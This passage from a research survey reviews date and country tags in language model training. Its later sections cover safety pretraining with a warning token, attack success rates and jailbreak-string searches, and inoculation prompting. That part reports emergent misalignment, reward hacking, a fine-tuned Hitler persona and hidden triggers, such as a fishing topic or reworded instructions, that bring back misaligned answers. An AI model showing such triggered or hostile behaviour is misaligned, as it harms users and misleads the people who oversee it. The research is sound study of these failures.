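Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were just harder, using questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose answers neither model could know, DeepSeek did slightly worse, with 0.23 against 0.21. Question difficulty can't easily explain this reversal, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

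Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem. For models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning contained no explicit references to later events, yet their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models (0.097 versus 0.067).

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, measured leakage in single answers by setting the cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before an event and counting how often the model gave the true outcome.

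| Model | 1 day | 14 days | 30 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 22.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 76.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after critique training | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.75% |

This count treats every correct prediction as a leak. A well-informed person can often guess an outcome the day before, so some of the answers in the first column may be legitimate. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the results of Gemini and the untrained Qwen model, whose rates barely fall when the cutoff is a month earlier.

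Wording and position also affected leakage. "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better before the question than after it. Wallat and colleagues had also found that models answer slightly better when the year comes first.

Prompts that tell a model to ignore what it learned after a given date are less effective when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested prompted cutoffs with questions about facts, word meanings and counterfactuals, using the counterfactuals to test for this indirect knowledge, and found that the method had potential but also limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) proposed recall-based prompts, which outperformed both direct answering and step-by-step reasoning on three benchmarks. The gains were largest on counterfactual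 questions, where the later knowledge is causally related to the question but not asked about directly.

### Training a model to spot later knowledge

The last row of the table comes from a method that Ding and colleagues call temporal critique fine-tuning. They argue that imitating good answers can't teach a model to respect a cutoff, because the same answer may be acceptable for one date and not for another. Their model therefore learns to judge answers:

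1. The researchers combine a question with a cutoff date and a candidate answer.
2. A stronger model writes a critique that points out any facts from after the cutoff, explains the problem and gives a verdict.
3. The smaller model trains to produce the critique and the verdict.

In use, the trained model answers directly without writing a critique. Average leakage in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 76.75% to 0.75%, compared with 35.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on answers. For encyclopedia-style texts, the share of statements containing later knowledge fell only from 21.8% to 14.0%, about the same level as GPT-5.4.

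The 0.75% rate is probably lower than ignorance alone would produce. A forecaster who doesn't know an outcome still sometimes guesses it, so a rate this close to zero suggests that the model avoids the true outcome or makes no prediction. This may be fine for a text written from an earlier point of view, but in a forecasting test it could make the score too low instead of too high.

### Switching off later experts

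*TiMoE* keeps later knowledge in separate networks that a program can switch off. Its developers divided 100 billion tokens of educational web text from 2013 to 2024 into six two-year periods and trained a GPT-2 model with 480 million parameters on each. For a question with a date, the program combines the predictions of the permitted models, called experts:

p(next | text) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(next | text)

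Here k runs over the permitted experts, and the weights wₖ sum to 1. The weights can be equal, or a small network called a router can set them based on the text. An expert trained on later text gets no weight. In the most thorough version, the router and the expert for each text's own period train together on another billion tokens.

The strength of this protection depends on which experts the model excludes. According to the paper's summary, it excludes every expert whose period ends after the question's date. But according to the description of the method, it also uses the expert whose period contains that date, so a question for 2017 could draw on text from 2018. The tests probably used this looser rule, since they include questions for 2013, for which the strict rule would leave no expert.

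With all six experts switched on, the best versions averaged 49.6% correct on eight general tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text and 47.8% for the experts on their own. Training takes about as much compute as for the single model, because each text goes to only one expert, apart from the short joint stage. But generating each token requires running up to six models. Extending the system to a new period requires adding one new expert and leaves the old ones unchanged.

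The developers also wrote 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included answers from earlier and later years. They report that TiMoE cut errors involving future knowledge by up to 15%. This figure doesn't measure how much later knowledge remains, because a model forced to choose among four options can pick a later answer by chance even when the later experts are off. TiMoE was also about 3% more accurate on these questions than models with 3 billion parameters that had the year in the prompt.

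The date of each text is the day a program collected the page, not the day someone wrote it. The slice for 2021 and 2022 therefore includes much older pages, which makes the experts less typical of their period. Using the collection date is safer for preventing leakage, because the collected text can't contain anything from after that day.

### Models trained only on earlier text

A simpler but more expensive solution is to train a model only on text from before the cutoff. ChronoGPT is a series of models with about 1.55 billion parameters each, one for each year-end cutoff from 1999 to 2024. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) added chat versions in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. They describe the chat models' forecasting accuracy as a conservative lower bound, the accuracy that remains without leakage.

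In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Training each model took about 100 billion tokens and 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

Fine-tuning could have reintroduced later knowledge, because modern people or models usually write the example answers. Yan and colleagues had a current model write questions and answers from each year's documents, using only words in the source document and a short list of function words such as conjunctions and pronouns. A script discarded anything that used other words. This restricts the vocabulary, but the choice of facts to ask about still comes from a current model.

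Yan and colleagues estimated the effect of lookahead by having the models judge whether 61,290 headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. The model from the year before each headline made useful predictions, as a one-standard-deviation rise in its verdict went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The 2024 model had training data from after most of the headlines, and the difference between its verdict and the earlier model's added a further 0.264 points per standard deviation. They attribute this addition to lookahead and consider better training data an unlikely cause, although the 2024 model also scored slightly higher on general tests than the earlier ones.

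Limiting a model to a certain date keeps later information out of a test only if every other part of the system is limited to that date too. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that a search component trained on later text can reintroduce lookahead through the documents it selects.

Other groups have built models of the more distant past, for which text is scarce.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Last year of text |
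|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Versions from 1913 to 1946 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (Polish) | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |

Old texts are hard to date reliably. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the scanned books they used for TypewriterLM. They report that Talkie can name the US president of 1936, six years after its cutoff. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the same model describes a second world war as unlikely, so some later facts can leak into a model while others do not.

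In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) measured how much later text had leaked into his own training data. His checks found 13 scans from a collection of modern editions, none of which the catalogue's date field had flagged. After training, he found that translations and late works from one library had also let in later text, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole collection. The models still seem to reflect their period. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words from after 1918 than on words of the time, a gap that modern Polish models do not show. Training all the models cost only about $104, but they are far too small to compare with current ones.

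TypewriterLM answered 43.3% of an easy set of school science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. TypewriterLM scored lower partly because it was trained on less text and partly because the test requires knowledge of modern language and science.

A cutoff also doesn't determine which year a model answers for. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* describes asking Talkie who the current US president is. Talkie may say Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, or James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Date tags can reduce this averaging across years. Training could in principle combine a cutoff that keeps out later knowledge with a date tag on each document that lets the model answer for a particular year before the cutoff.

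### Using dated models to detect memory

Dated models also provide a baseline for testing ordinary ones. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the date of each of 100 quarters and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random strong quarter above a random weak one, so guessing should score 0.5.

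Some models scored higher even though their training text did not contain most of the answers. The ChronoGPT version trained on text up to 2011 scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards. A model may give mostly the same answer for a whole era, which can match the economy by luck. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them clearly beat the 0.48 scored by a ChronoGPT series in which each question went to a version whose training text could not contain the outcome. This is good evidence of memory, although most of the modern models were also larger.

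Arunkumar and colleagues could not show that memory improved forecasts. They had the models read statements and minutes from the US central bank, then used the readings to estimate current growth. Compared with the dated series, models with later knowledge had errors ranging from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower. The test covered only 50 quarters, too few to reliably detect reductions smaller than about 9% to 13%. The stock test by Yan and colleagues had over 61,000 observations, which may be why it found an effect.

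### Guarantee, data and price

| Method | Protection from later knowledge | Text the model can use | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date tag | No guarantee | All years | One model and a few extra tokens |
| Experts by period | Depends on the masking rule and the dates of the texts | Earlier periods, each learned by a small model | About one training run, but several models for every token |
| Separate dated models | Depends on the dates of the texts | Everything before the cutoff | A full training run for every date |

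A tag is usually enough for a question about who held an office in 2015, where a leak of later information does little harm. For a test of forecasting, only the other two methods give a reason to believe that the model didn't know the outcome. Experts take less compute when many dates are needed, but very few are available for early dates. A question for 2014, for example, can use only one expert, which was trained on 8.7 billion tokens.

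The loss of quality from a strict cutoff is shrinking, at least for recent years. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) trained dated models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. These models scored within a few percentage points of open models such as Gemma-3-4B on standard tests. Historical models can't grow in the same way, because the supply of old text is limited and much of it exists only as poor scans.

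## Country and region tags, 2021 to 2026

The school year starts in April in Japan, around the end of January in Australia, and in August or September in the United States. A model trained on all of these dates may still answer "September" to anyone who asks when school starts. Dhingra and colleagues described the same averaging for prime ministers, but across years instead of countries. If 60% of the training text on the subject comes from places where the answer is September, a model that always picks the most likely answer will answer "September" every time.

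### The default country

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) measured this default in 32 models. They wrote 44 questions without naming a country, on topics such as the emergency phone number and the legal drinking age, and translated them into 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, half of the responses included the US answer, although it was correct only 26% of the time for the countries that speak those languages. Much of the excess came from the 17.5% of responses that gave the correct local answer and added the US one. In another 6.5%, the US answer replaced the local one.

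Among countries that share a language, the models' answers were skewed towards those with more speakers. Answers in Spanish fitted Mexico and Spain more often than they would if spread evenly across countries, and Honduras and Bolivia less often. This would be expected if larger populations write more of the training text.

The language of a prompt can also act as a rough place tag. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven chatbots about 60 legal and administrative topics, such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When they asked for a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to English prompts assumed US rules and 53.3% of the replies to Chinese prompts assumed China's. For the three chatbots from Chinese developers, 81.1% of the replies to English prompts assumed US rules. One possible cause is that English terms like "income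 tax" mostly appear near the names of American institutions in training text, but the test can't separate this from the effects of fine-tuning or of hidden instructions from the provider. Prompt language is a poor guide to which country immigrants and students abroad mean, because they often ask about one country's rules in another country's language.

Naming the country in a prompt makes models much better at answering questions about its culture, so the knowledge is often already in the model. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, put "I live in [country]" before English questions about culture. Most models scored over 10 percentage points higher with these prompts than with the same questions in the local language and no country named. A single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency,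 closed most of this gap. But naming the country also made short stories more similar and more stereotyped.

### City vectors and coordinates

In *LMSOC* (2021), Kulkarni, Mishra and Haghighi of Twitter compared an ordinary BERT with two versions that received the city of each tweet's author. One used a separate control code for each city, as in CTRL. The other used a vector computed from a network that links each city to its five nearest neighbours, so that nearby cities have similar vectors. The researchers trained the models on 10 million tweets from ten US cities and tested them on the 50 largest US cities, most of which were not in the training data.

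| Test | No location | Control codes | City vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the author's state | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Naming the state's most popular American football team | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Median distance to the city suggested for a drive to work | 957 km | 905 km | 178 km |

The scores in the first two rows are mean reciprocal ranks. A question scores 1 if the right answer is the model's top choice, 1/2 if it is the second choice, and so on. Control codes did worse because the code for a new city has no learned meaning. A new city's vector resembles those of its neighbours, so the model can apply what it learned about them. For Buffalo, in New York State, the model with vectors suggested driving to Toronto, which is closer than New York City.

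Hofmann, Glavaš and colleagues (2022), in *Geographic Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models*, continued training BERT-style models on social media posts with known coordinates. The models had to fill in hidden words and predict each post's longitude and latitude, rather than receive the location as input. This resembles placing a tag after the text, which teaches a model how wording varies by place but doesn't let users set a location.

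The models then had to choose which of 14 cities in Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia a post came from, a task they had not trained on. The model trained on coordinates was right for 31.9% of posts, compared with 14.4% for a model trained on the same extra text without coordinates. The model without coordinates answered only Belgrade, Sarajevo or Zagreb, the city names that appear most often in text.

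### MAPLE and its paired questions

*MAPLE* tests a place tag that users can set. Researchers at George Mason University pretrained models on English-language news from 18 countries. Each tagged article begins with its web address, country and continent, followed by the title and the body. Each tagged model has an untagged counterpart with the same design, trained on the same articles for the same 41.9 billion tokens.

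The developers also built LocalNewsQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, of which 17,000 name a country and 1,700 don't. Each of the 1,700 has one right answer for a target country and another for a contrast country. For example, one question is about the name the news would probably use for a kindergarten programme for four- and five-year-olds, which is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States.

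GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, and a program kept those it could find supporting sources for. Three people then checked a sample and accepted 46 of 50 questions without a country. But the wording is not always neutral. The kindergarten question mentions "a province", which suggests Canada.

The main measure is how often a model switches its preference correctly. In the kindergarten example, the model must give "JK-SK" a higher score than "Pre-K-K" when the country in the prompt is Canada, and a lower score when it is the United States. The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the two other options don't count. A model that ignores the country never switches, and one that chose at random for each country would get both right 25% of the time.

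### Tags in training and tags in use

A tagged model could do better because of what it learned in pretraining or because its prompt states the country. To separate these two effects, the developers tested tagged and untagged models with and without the place in the prompt. The table gives the share of the 1,700 pairs on which each model switched correctly, averaged over five orderings of the answer options.

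| Pretraining | Place in the prompt | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged | No | 0% | 0% |
| Tagged | No | 0% | 0% |
| Untagged | Yes | 6.04% | 21.36% |
| Tagged | Yes | 7.78% | 24.13% |

The zeros are unavoidable because the prompts for the two countries are identical without the place. The effect of tagged pretraining is the difference between the last two rows, which is 1.74 points for the smaller model (a 29% relative gain) and 2.77 points for the 3-billion-parameter model (13%). The developers trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of these gains.

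Stating the place had a much larger effect. At 3 billion parameters, it raised the untagged model's switching rate from 0 to 21.36%, nearly nine-tenths of what the tagged model achieved. An untagged model can use this information because the prompt also names the country in ordinary sentences such as "This question is about Sri Lanka."

The larger untagged model switched on 15 percentage points more pairs than the smaller one, which suggests that size also matters far more than tagged pretraining. Some of that gap may come from the prompts, however, because only the larger model's prompt included an instruction to answer for the stated country, "not a different country", and it laid out the options differently.

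Results for 20 ordinary models with up to about 4 billion parameters also suggest caution about the effect of size. With the place in the prompt, these models switched on between 2.3% and 25.3% of pairs. The best, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, did about as well as the tagged model of that size but had trained on far more text. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, the 2-billion-parameter base model switched on 22.4% of pairs and the 4-billion-parameter one on only 3.6%.

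Even the larger tagged model failed on about three-quarters of the pairs. On a stricter measure, which requires picking the right option out of four for both countries, it succeeded on only 8.8%. The tag is therefore far from reliable for getting a chosen country's answer, at least in models this small.

### What the larger accuracy gains measure

*MAPLE* also reports that accuracy on the questions without a country rose by 6.7 points at 1 billion parameters and 9.2 points at 3 billion. These gains come from a different comparison than the gains in switching, which look much less impressive. Here the tagged model had the place in its prompt, while the untagged model had no place information in training or in the prompt, and so no indication of which country's answer was wanted.

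The 6.7 and 9.2 points therefore measure the combined benefit of training with tags and being given the country, compared with an ordinary model that isn't given it. A developer deciding whether to keep tags in the training data needs to know how much they add when users state the country anyway, which the switching test measures. Accuracy on the questions that name the country supports the same conclusion. Both models were given the country in those questions, and the tagged model led by only 0.9 points at the smaller size and 2.1 at the larger.

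The developers also ran the 3-billion-parameter models on six outside tests. The tagged model scored 13.5 points higher than the untagged one on everyday life in different cultures, 8.4 higher on public opinion, 5.1 on social norms and 3.9 on exam questions that depend on culture. Its 5.3-point lead on geographic facts was within the margin of error, and there was no difference on a test of values. Only the tagged model was given the place, so these tests do not isolate the effect of pretraining either. Stating the place to the ordinary models gave mixed results. This hints that tagged pretraining makes a stated place more useful, but those models differ from the tagged one in many other ways.

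Tagged pretraining hurt performance when the tag was missing. In a check with a different 1-billion-parameter design, the tagged model's perplexity on news was 9.33 with tags and 10.45 without them, compared with 9.85 and 9.97 for the untagged model. The MAPLE recipe has no share of untagged data and no cooldown to reduce this effect.

### Which fields helped

The developers trained more models with only some of the tag's fields to find out which ones mattered. The web address alone lowered perplexity almost as much as the full tag. The country or the continent alone helped less, and adding either to the address changed little. About 43% of the addresses contain a country code, most often at the end of the domain name, and a model can also learn where a familiar newspaper is based.

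However, this comparison measured perplexity, not switching. An address also indicates the newspaper's style and often contains some words of the headline, which help a model predict the article but give no information about the country. The result does not show that an address would work as well as a country name for getting the right local answer.

Tags also could not replace missing text. The developers left out one continent at a time and trained on the other three, with and without tags. Perplexity on the missing continent's news rose in every case. A tag can help a model sort the facts it has read, but a country's name contains no information about institutions missing from the training text. Leaving out America did the least harm, probably because news from the other continents covers many of the same subjects.

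### The publisher's country

The country tag in *MAPLE* marks where an article comes from, which is not always the place it is about. A British newspaper's report on a Kenyan election gets the tag for the United Kingdom. In the test, the country in the prompt is the place where the answer should be true, which matches the tag's meaning for domestic news but not for foreign news. Publication dates cause the same problem when an article describes an earlier event.

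Even the publisher's country can be hard to determine. *Mapping The Media*, from the GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide, gives the example of Vanguard News, a Nigerian outlet whose website was long registered to a home address in a small English town. The African news service allAfrica has offices in several African cities but registered its site to its Washington office. Most news sites' addresses don't end in a country code, and a server's location is weak evidence of the publisher's country because many outlets rent server space abroad.

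The GDELT Project assigns each outlet a country using its domain's country ending if there is one, then the country the outlet mentions most, and only then the domain's registration. Across more than 750 million articles, the project found that outlets worldwide report mainly on places near them, which probably explains why a publisher's country works as a tag. The method still gives odd results for international bodies. The World Health Organization's site, for example, mentioned Guinea most in 2014 and Nigeria most from 2015 to 2018.

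Labelling each article by the places it mentions would come closer to what users want from a country tag, but the tag would no longer reflect the publisher's vocabulary. A British reporter writing about American schools, for example, uses British words for American facts. To let users choose vocabulary and facts independently, a model would need separate tags for the publisher's country and the country the article is about.

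## Tags that mark harmful or unwanted text, 2025 to 2026

People usually add a tag to a prompt to get more text of the tagged kind. Developers can also tag text that a model should learn from but not imitate, then leave the tag out when using the model. Ideally, the model associates the unwanted behaviour with the tag. Korbak and colleagues marked good sentences as well as bad ones, so their users had to put the good token before every prompt. The methods in this section mark only the unwanted text, so an ordinary prompt should be enough to get good behaviour.

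### A warning token in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They first scored its web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model and a small classifier each gave a score, and the researchers used the higher one so that they would rarely miss harmful text.

A language model then rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to explain its context and risks. It turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics, which the paper calls moral education.

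The tag is a special token that warns of potentially unsafe content. Maini and colleagues inserted it into harmful text at random positions amounting to 5% of the length, and never into safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the safest model. The token counts towards the loss, so the model learns to predict where it will appear. If every position in harmful text has a 5% chance of being followed by the token, then

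p(token next | text) ≈ 0.05 · p(harmful | text)

The token's probability therefore works as a built-in detector. It would be about 0.04 for a text that the model considers 80% likely to be harmful, and 0.001 for one that it considers 2% likely to be. An algorithm called Safe Beam Search uses this probability to choose among several candidate texts:

1. The model proposes several next tokens for each candidate text.
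2. For each extended text, the model computes the probability that the warning token would come next.
3. The program discards the half of the extended texts with the highest probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps those that the model considers most likely overall, then repeats the process.

Because the rule is relative, it keeps half of the extended texts even if all of them are harmful. A perfectly trained model would also treat the token's absence as a sign of safety, since only 0.6% of harmful passages would run for 100 tokens without it (0.95¹⁰⁰). Users' prompts never contain the token, so the detector could be weaker on long prompts.

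Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. All the models had low rates after ordinary safety training, but the rates diverged when the researchers fine-tuned the models further on school mathematics problems, which are harmless but tend to erode safety training. The table gives the rates after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
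|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus the warning token | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, which fits the earlier argument for keeping bad text in the training data. Rewriting, refusals and moral education together lowered the rate to 20.0%, and adding the token lowered it by about 12 more points. The last row appears to combine the token with Safe Beam Search, so it does not show whether the token helps during ordinary generation.

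A model trained with the token only in fine-tuning had a rate of about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the token has to be present from pretraining. However, this model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text, so the difference in training data probably explains part of its 22-point disadvantage.

### When to introduce the token

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the interventions began. They trained models on only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion training tokens, then on a mixture that included the rewritten text, the refusals and the warning token. They trained another model on only safe text throughout.

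Starting at 0% led to the lowest attack success rates with Safe Beam Search, before and after fine-tuning. It also made harmful and safe text easiest to distinguish using the model's internal state. Longer exposure to the token probably made its meaning more reliable.

With ordinary sampling, which does not use the token's probability, a later start was usually better. Models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before the mathematics fine-tuning, and the 20% model was the safest after it. Sam and colleagues suggest that models may learn safety lessons more deeply after learning general language and facts.

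Even with the search, an early start was not the best defence against every attack. The models that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than the other two when an algorithm looked for character strings that would break each model's refusals.

A later start also means fewer rewritten and tagged texts, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. But more of this text did not always make a model safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. The token and rewritten text did not seem to reduce general ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2% for the 0% start and 36.1% for the model with only safe text. With the search, an early start led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests.

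### Inoculation prompting

Fine-tuning data can teach a model unwanted traits along with useful ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt before the training examples, instructing the model to show the unwanted trait, and removed it when they used the model. The prompt is a tag in plain language, and the examples do not change.

In the simplest experiment, the training data were mathematics problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

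Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it with two neutral system prompts. The table gives the share of answers that had only one of the two traits.

| Instruction in training | English capitals, helpful-assistant prompt | Spanish without capitals, helpful-assistant prompt | English capitals, prompt to be concise | Spanish without capitals, prompt to be concise |
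|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

The fine-tuning data contained no answers in English with capitals or in Spanish without them, so the instruction separated two traits that always occurred together in the data. But the share of answers in English with capitals more than doubled with a different neutral prompt, so how well the wanted trait carried over depended on the prompt.

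Tags can also reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave elsewhere. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may express hostility to humans in ordinary conversation. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example of insecure code. When they then asked the model eight open questions 100 times each without that instruction, the rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero. The model still wrote insecure code, possibly because the instruction described general malice and not insecure code specifically.

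Anthropic has also used the method to train its own models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the method cut the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) by 75% to 90%.

### Why an expected trait changes the model less

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The loss function supports this. At each position, training raises the correct token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 after a neutral prompt and 0.9 after the instruction to speak Spanish, the increase is proportional to 0.99 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely,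 so the model still has to learn them.

If this account is right, an instruction should work only when the model already connects it with the trait. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt describing subtle errors in the code worked, while a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors had no effect.

In another test, Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they used a neutral prompt instead, the model answered in German even as Bob. The Alice prompt worked as an inoculation because the model had already learned to answer in German as Alice. In a version with Spanish and capital letters, one of the two names worked only weakly.

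Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, compared how strongly different instructions bring out a trait before training with how well they suppress it afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings, but three instructions that made a model very sycophantic did not work well as inoculations. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the imperfect correlation makes it difficult to choose a good instruction in advance, and more passes through the training data sometimes weaken the effect.

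### Traits that an instruction cannot bring out

On the same account, the method should fail when no instruction can produce the trait. This can happen with a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. None of the inoculation prompts that Wichers and colleagues tried on a Qwen 2 base model led to any reward hacking.

Riché and colleagues tested three such cases. The first model had to learn French from answers written in an unfamiliar cipher, without learning to write in the cipher. The second was a safety-trained model that refused to produce hate speech even when instructed to, and the third was a base model that tended to flatter users. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these tests, and it did not stop the models from learning to write in the cipher or produce hate speech.

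### Wanted traits that depend on the instruction

When the same instruction comes before every training example, a model can tie everything it learns, including the useful parts, to that instruction. Tan and colleagues saw a sign of this when the instruction to speak Spanish also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less often.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this effect in seven set-ups. In one, they trained a model on playful French answers, aiming to keep the French and lose the playfulness. A fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both traits. When they used thousands of rewordings instead, the model kept most of its French and became only slightly more playful. In most other set-ups, however, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

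In a few experiments, an irrelevant sentence such as "Honey never spoils" had much of the effect of a real inoculation prompt. Part of the apparent benefit therefore comes from testing the model with a different prompt from the one used in training, which weakens any learned trait. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, however, irrelevant sentences did not suppress either trait. Riché and Warncke still think that inoculation itself causes most of the effect when the method succeeds, but they trained each model only once.

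### Unwanted behaviour that returns

If a model has tied a trait to an instruction, restoring the instruction should bring the trait back, but other prompts can too. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" led their inoculated models, which had been trained on insecure code, to give misaligned answers.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads it to take on the persona of Adolf Hitler. The dataset mixes 90 answers that match his biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer, with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction, which the researchers also used in the tests. Models with ordinary fine-tuning said their name was Hitler in 31% of answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".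 They excluded one from the analysis because it still showed the persona, but the other nine almost never gave the name without a system prompt.

When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100%, above the original 31%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% in some models to 90% in others. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. The pattern was similar but weaker for general misalignment, with 11% of answers misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, 6% after inoculation and 13% when the instruction was present.

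The outcome depends on the instruction. When the instruction was instead about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century might have, the persona disappeared in every model and returned only with very similar wording.

An opposite instruction may work as a trigger because it contains most of the same words. Tan and colleagues had an earlier, similar result when they tried to stop a model from picking up a liking for owls from another model's lists of numbers. An instruction to hate owls worked as an inoculation, but one to love birds did not. However, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that brought a trait back most strongly put the model in an internal state close to its state during the inoculated training. This closeness predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did.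 The evidence is only correlational and comes from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduces the problem without eliminating it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against giving false answers to trivia questions. When the original instruction was restored, about 12% of its answers to other questions were misaligned after training on its own false answers, compared with 22% after training on another model's. Similar and opposite instructions had no effect on the model trained on its own answers.

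A model can also learn to treat a subject, such as fish, as a trigger for harmful text when nobody has added a tag. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

### Inoculation adapters

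Because the problem comes from tying a trait to words, Riché and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove. They trained one adapter on text that shows only the unwanted trait, then froze it and left it attached while a second adapter learned from the mixed data. Finally, they discarded the first adapter and used the model with only the second.

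The first adapter makes the unwanted trait expected, as an instruction would, but the method doesn't need an instruction that elicits the trait. In the cipher test, the models saw no unencoded French words during fine-tuning, yet they learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher. Adapters also suppressed the hate speech and the flattery in the other two difficult cases.

After training with the adapter, prompts that resembled or contradicted an inoculation instruction brought the unwanted trait back much less often, and more weakly, than they did after inoculation prompting. But across nine set-ups, the basic adapter preserved less of the wanted trait than an inoculation instruction did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength for each token preserved more of the wanted trait, but they suppressed the unwanted one less and left more prompts that could trigger it. The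 margins of error are wide, so the size of the overall advantage is uncertain.

### Inoculating only part of the data

Another repair keeps the instruction but shows the model how to behave without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) assume that a developer can identify a few clean examples, which have the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. In their main tests, 5% of the data was clean, and the researchers repeated those examples to make up 25% of training. They gave the clean examples varied prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and direct negations of the inoculation instruction. All the other examples had the inoculation instruction.

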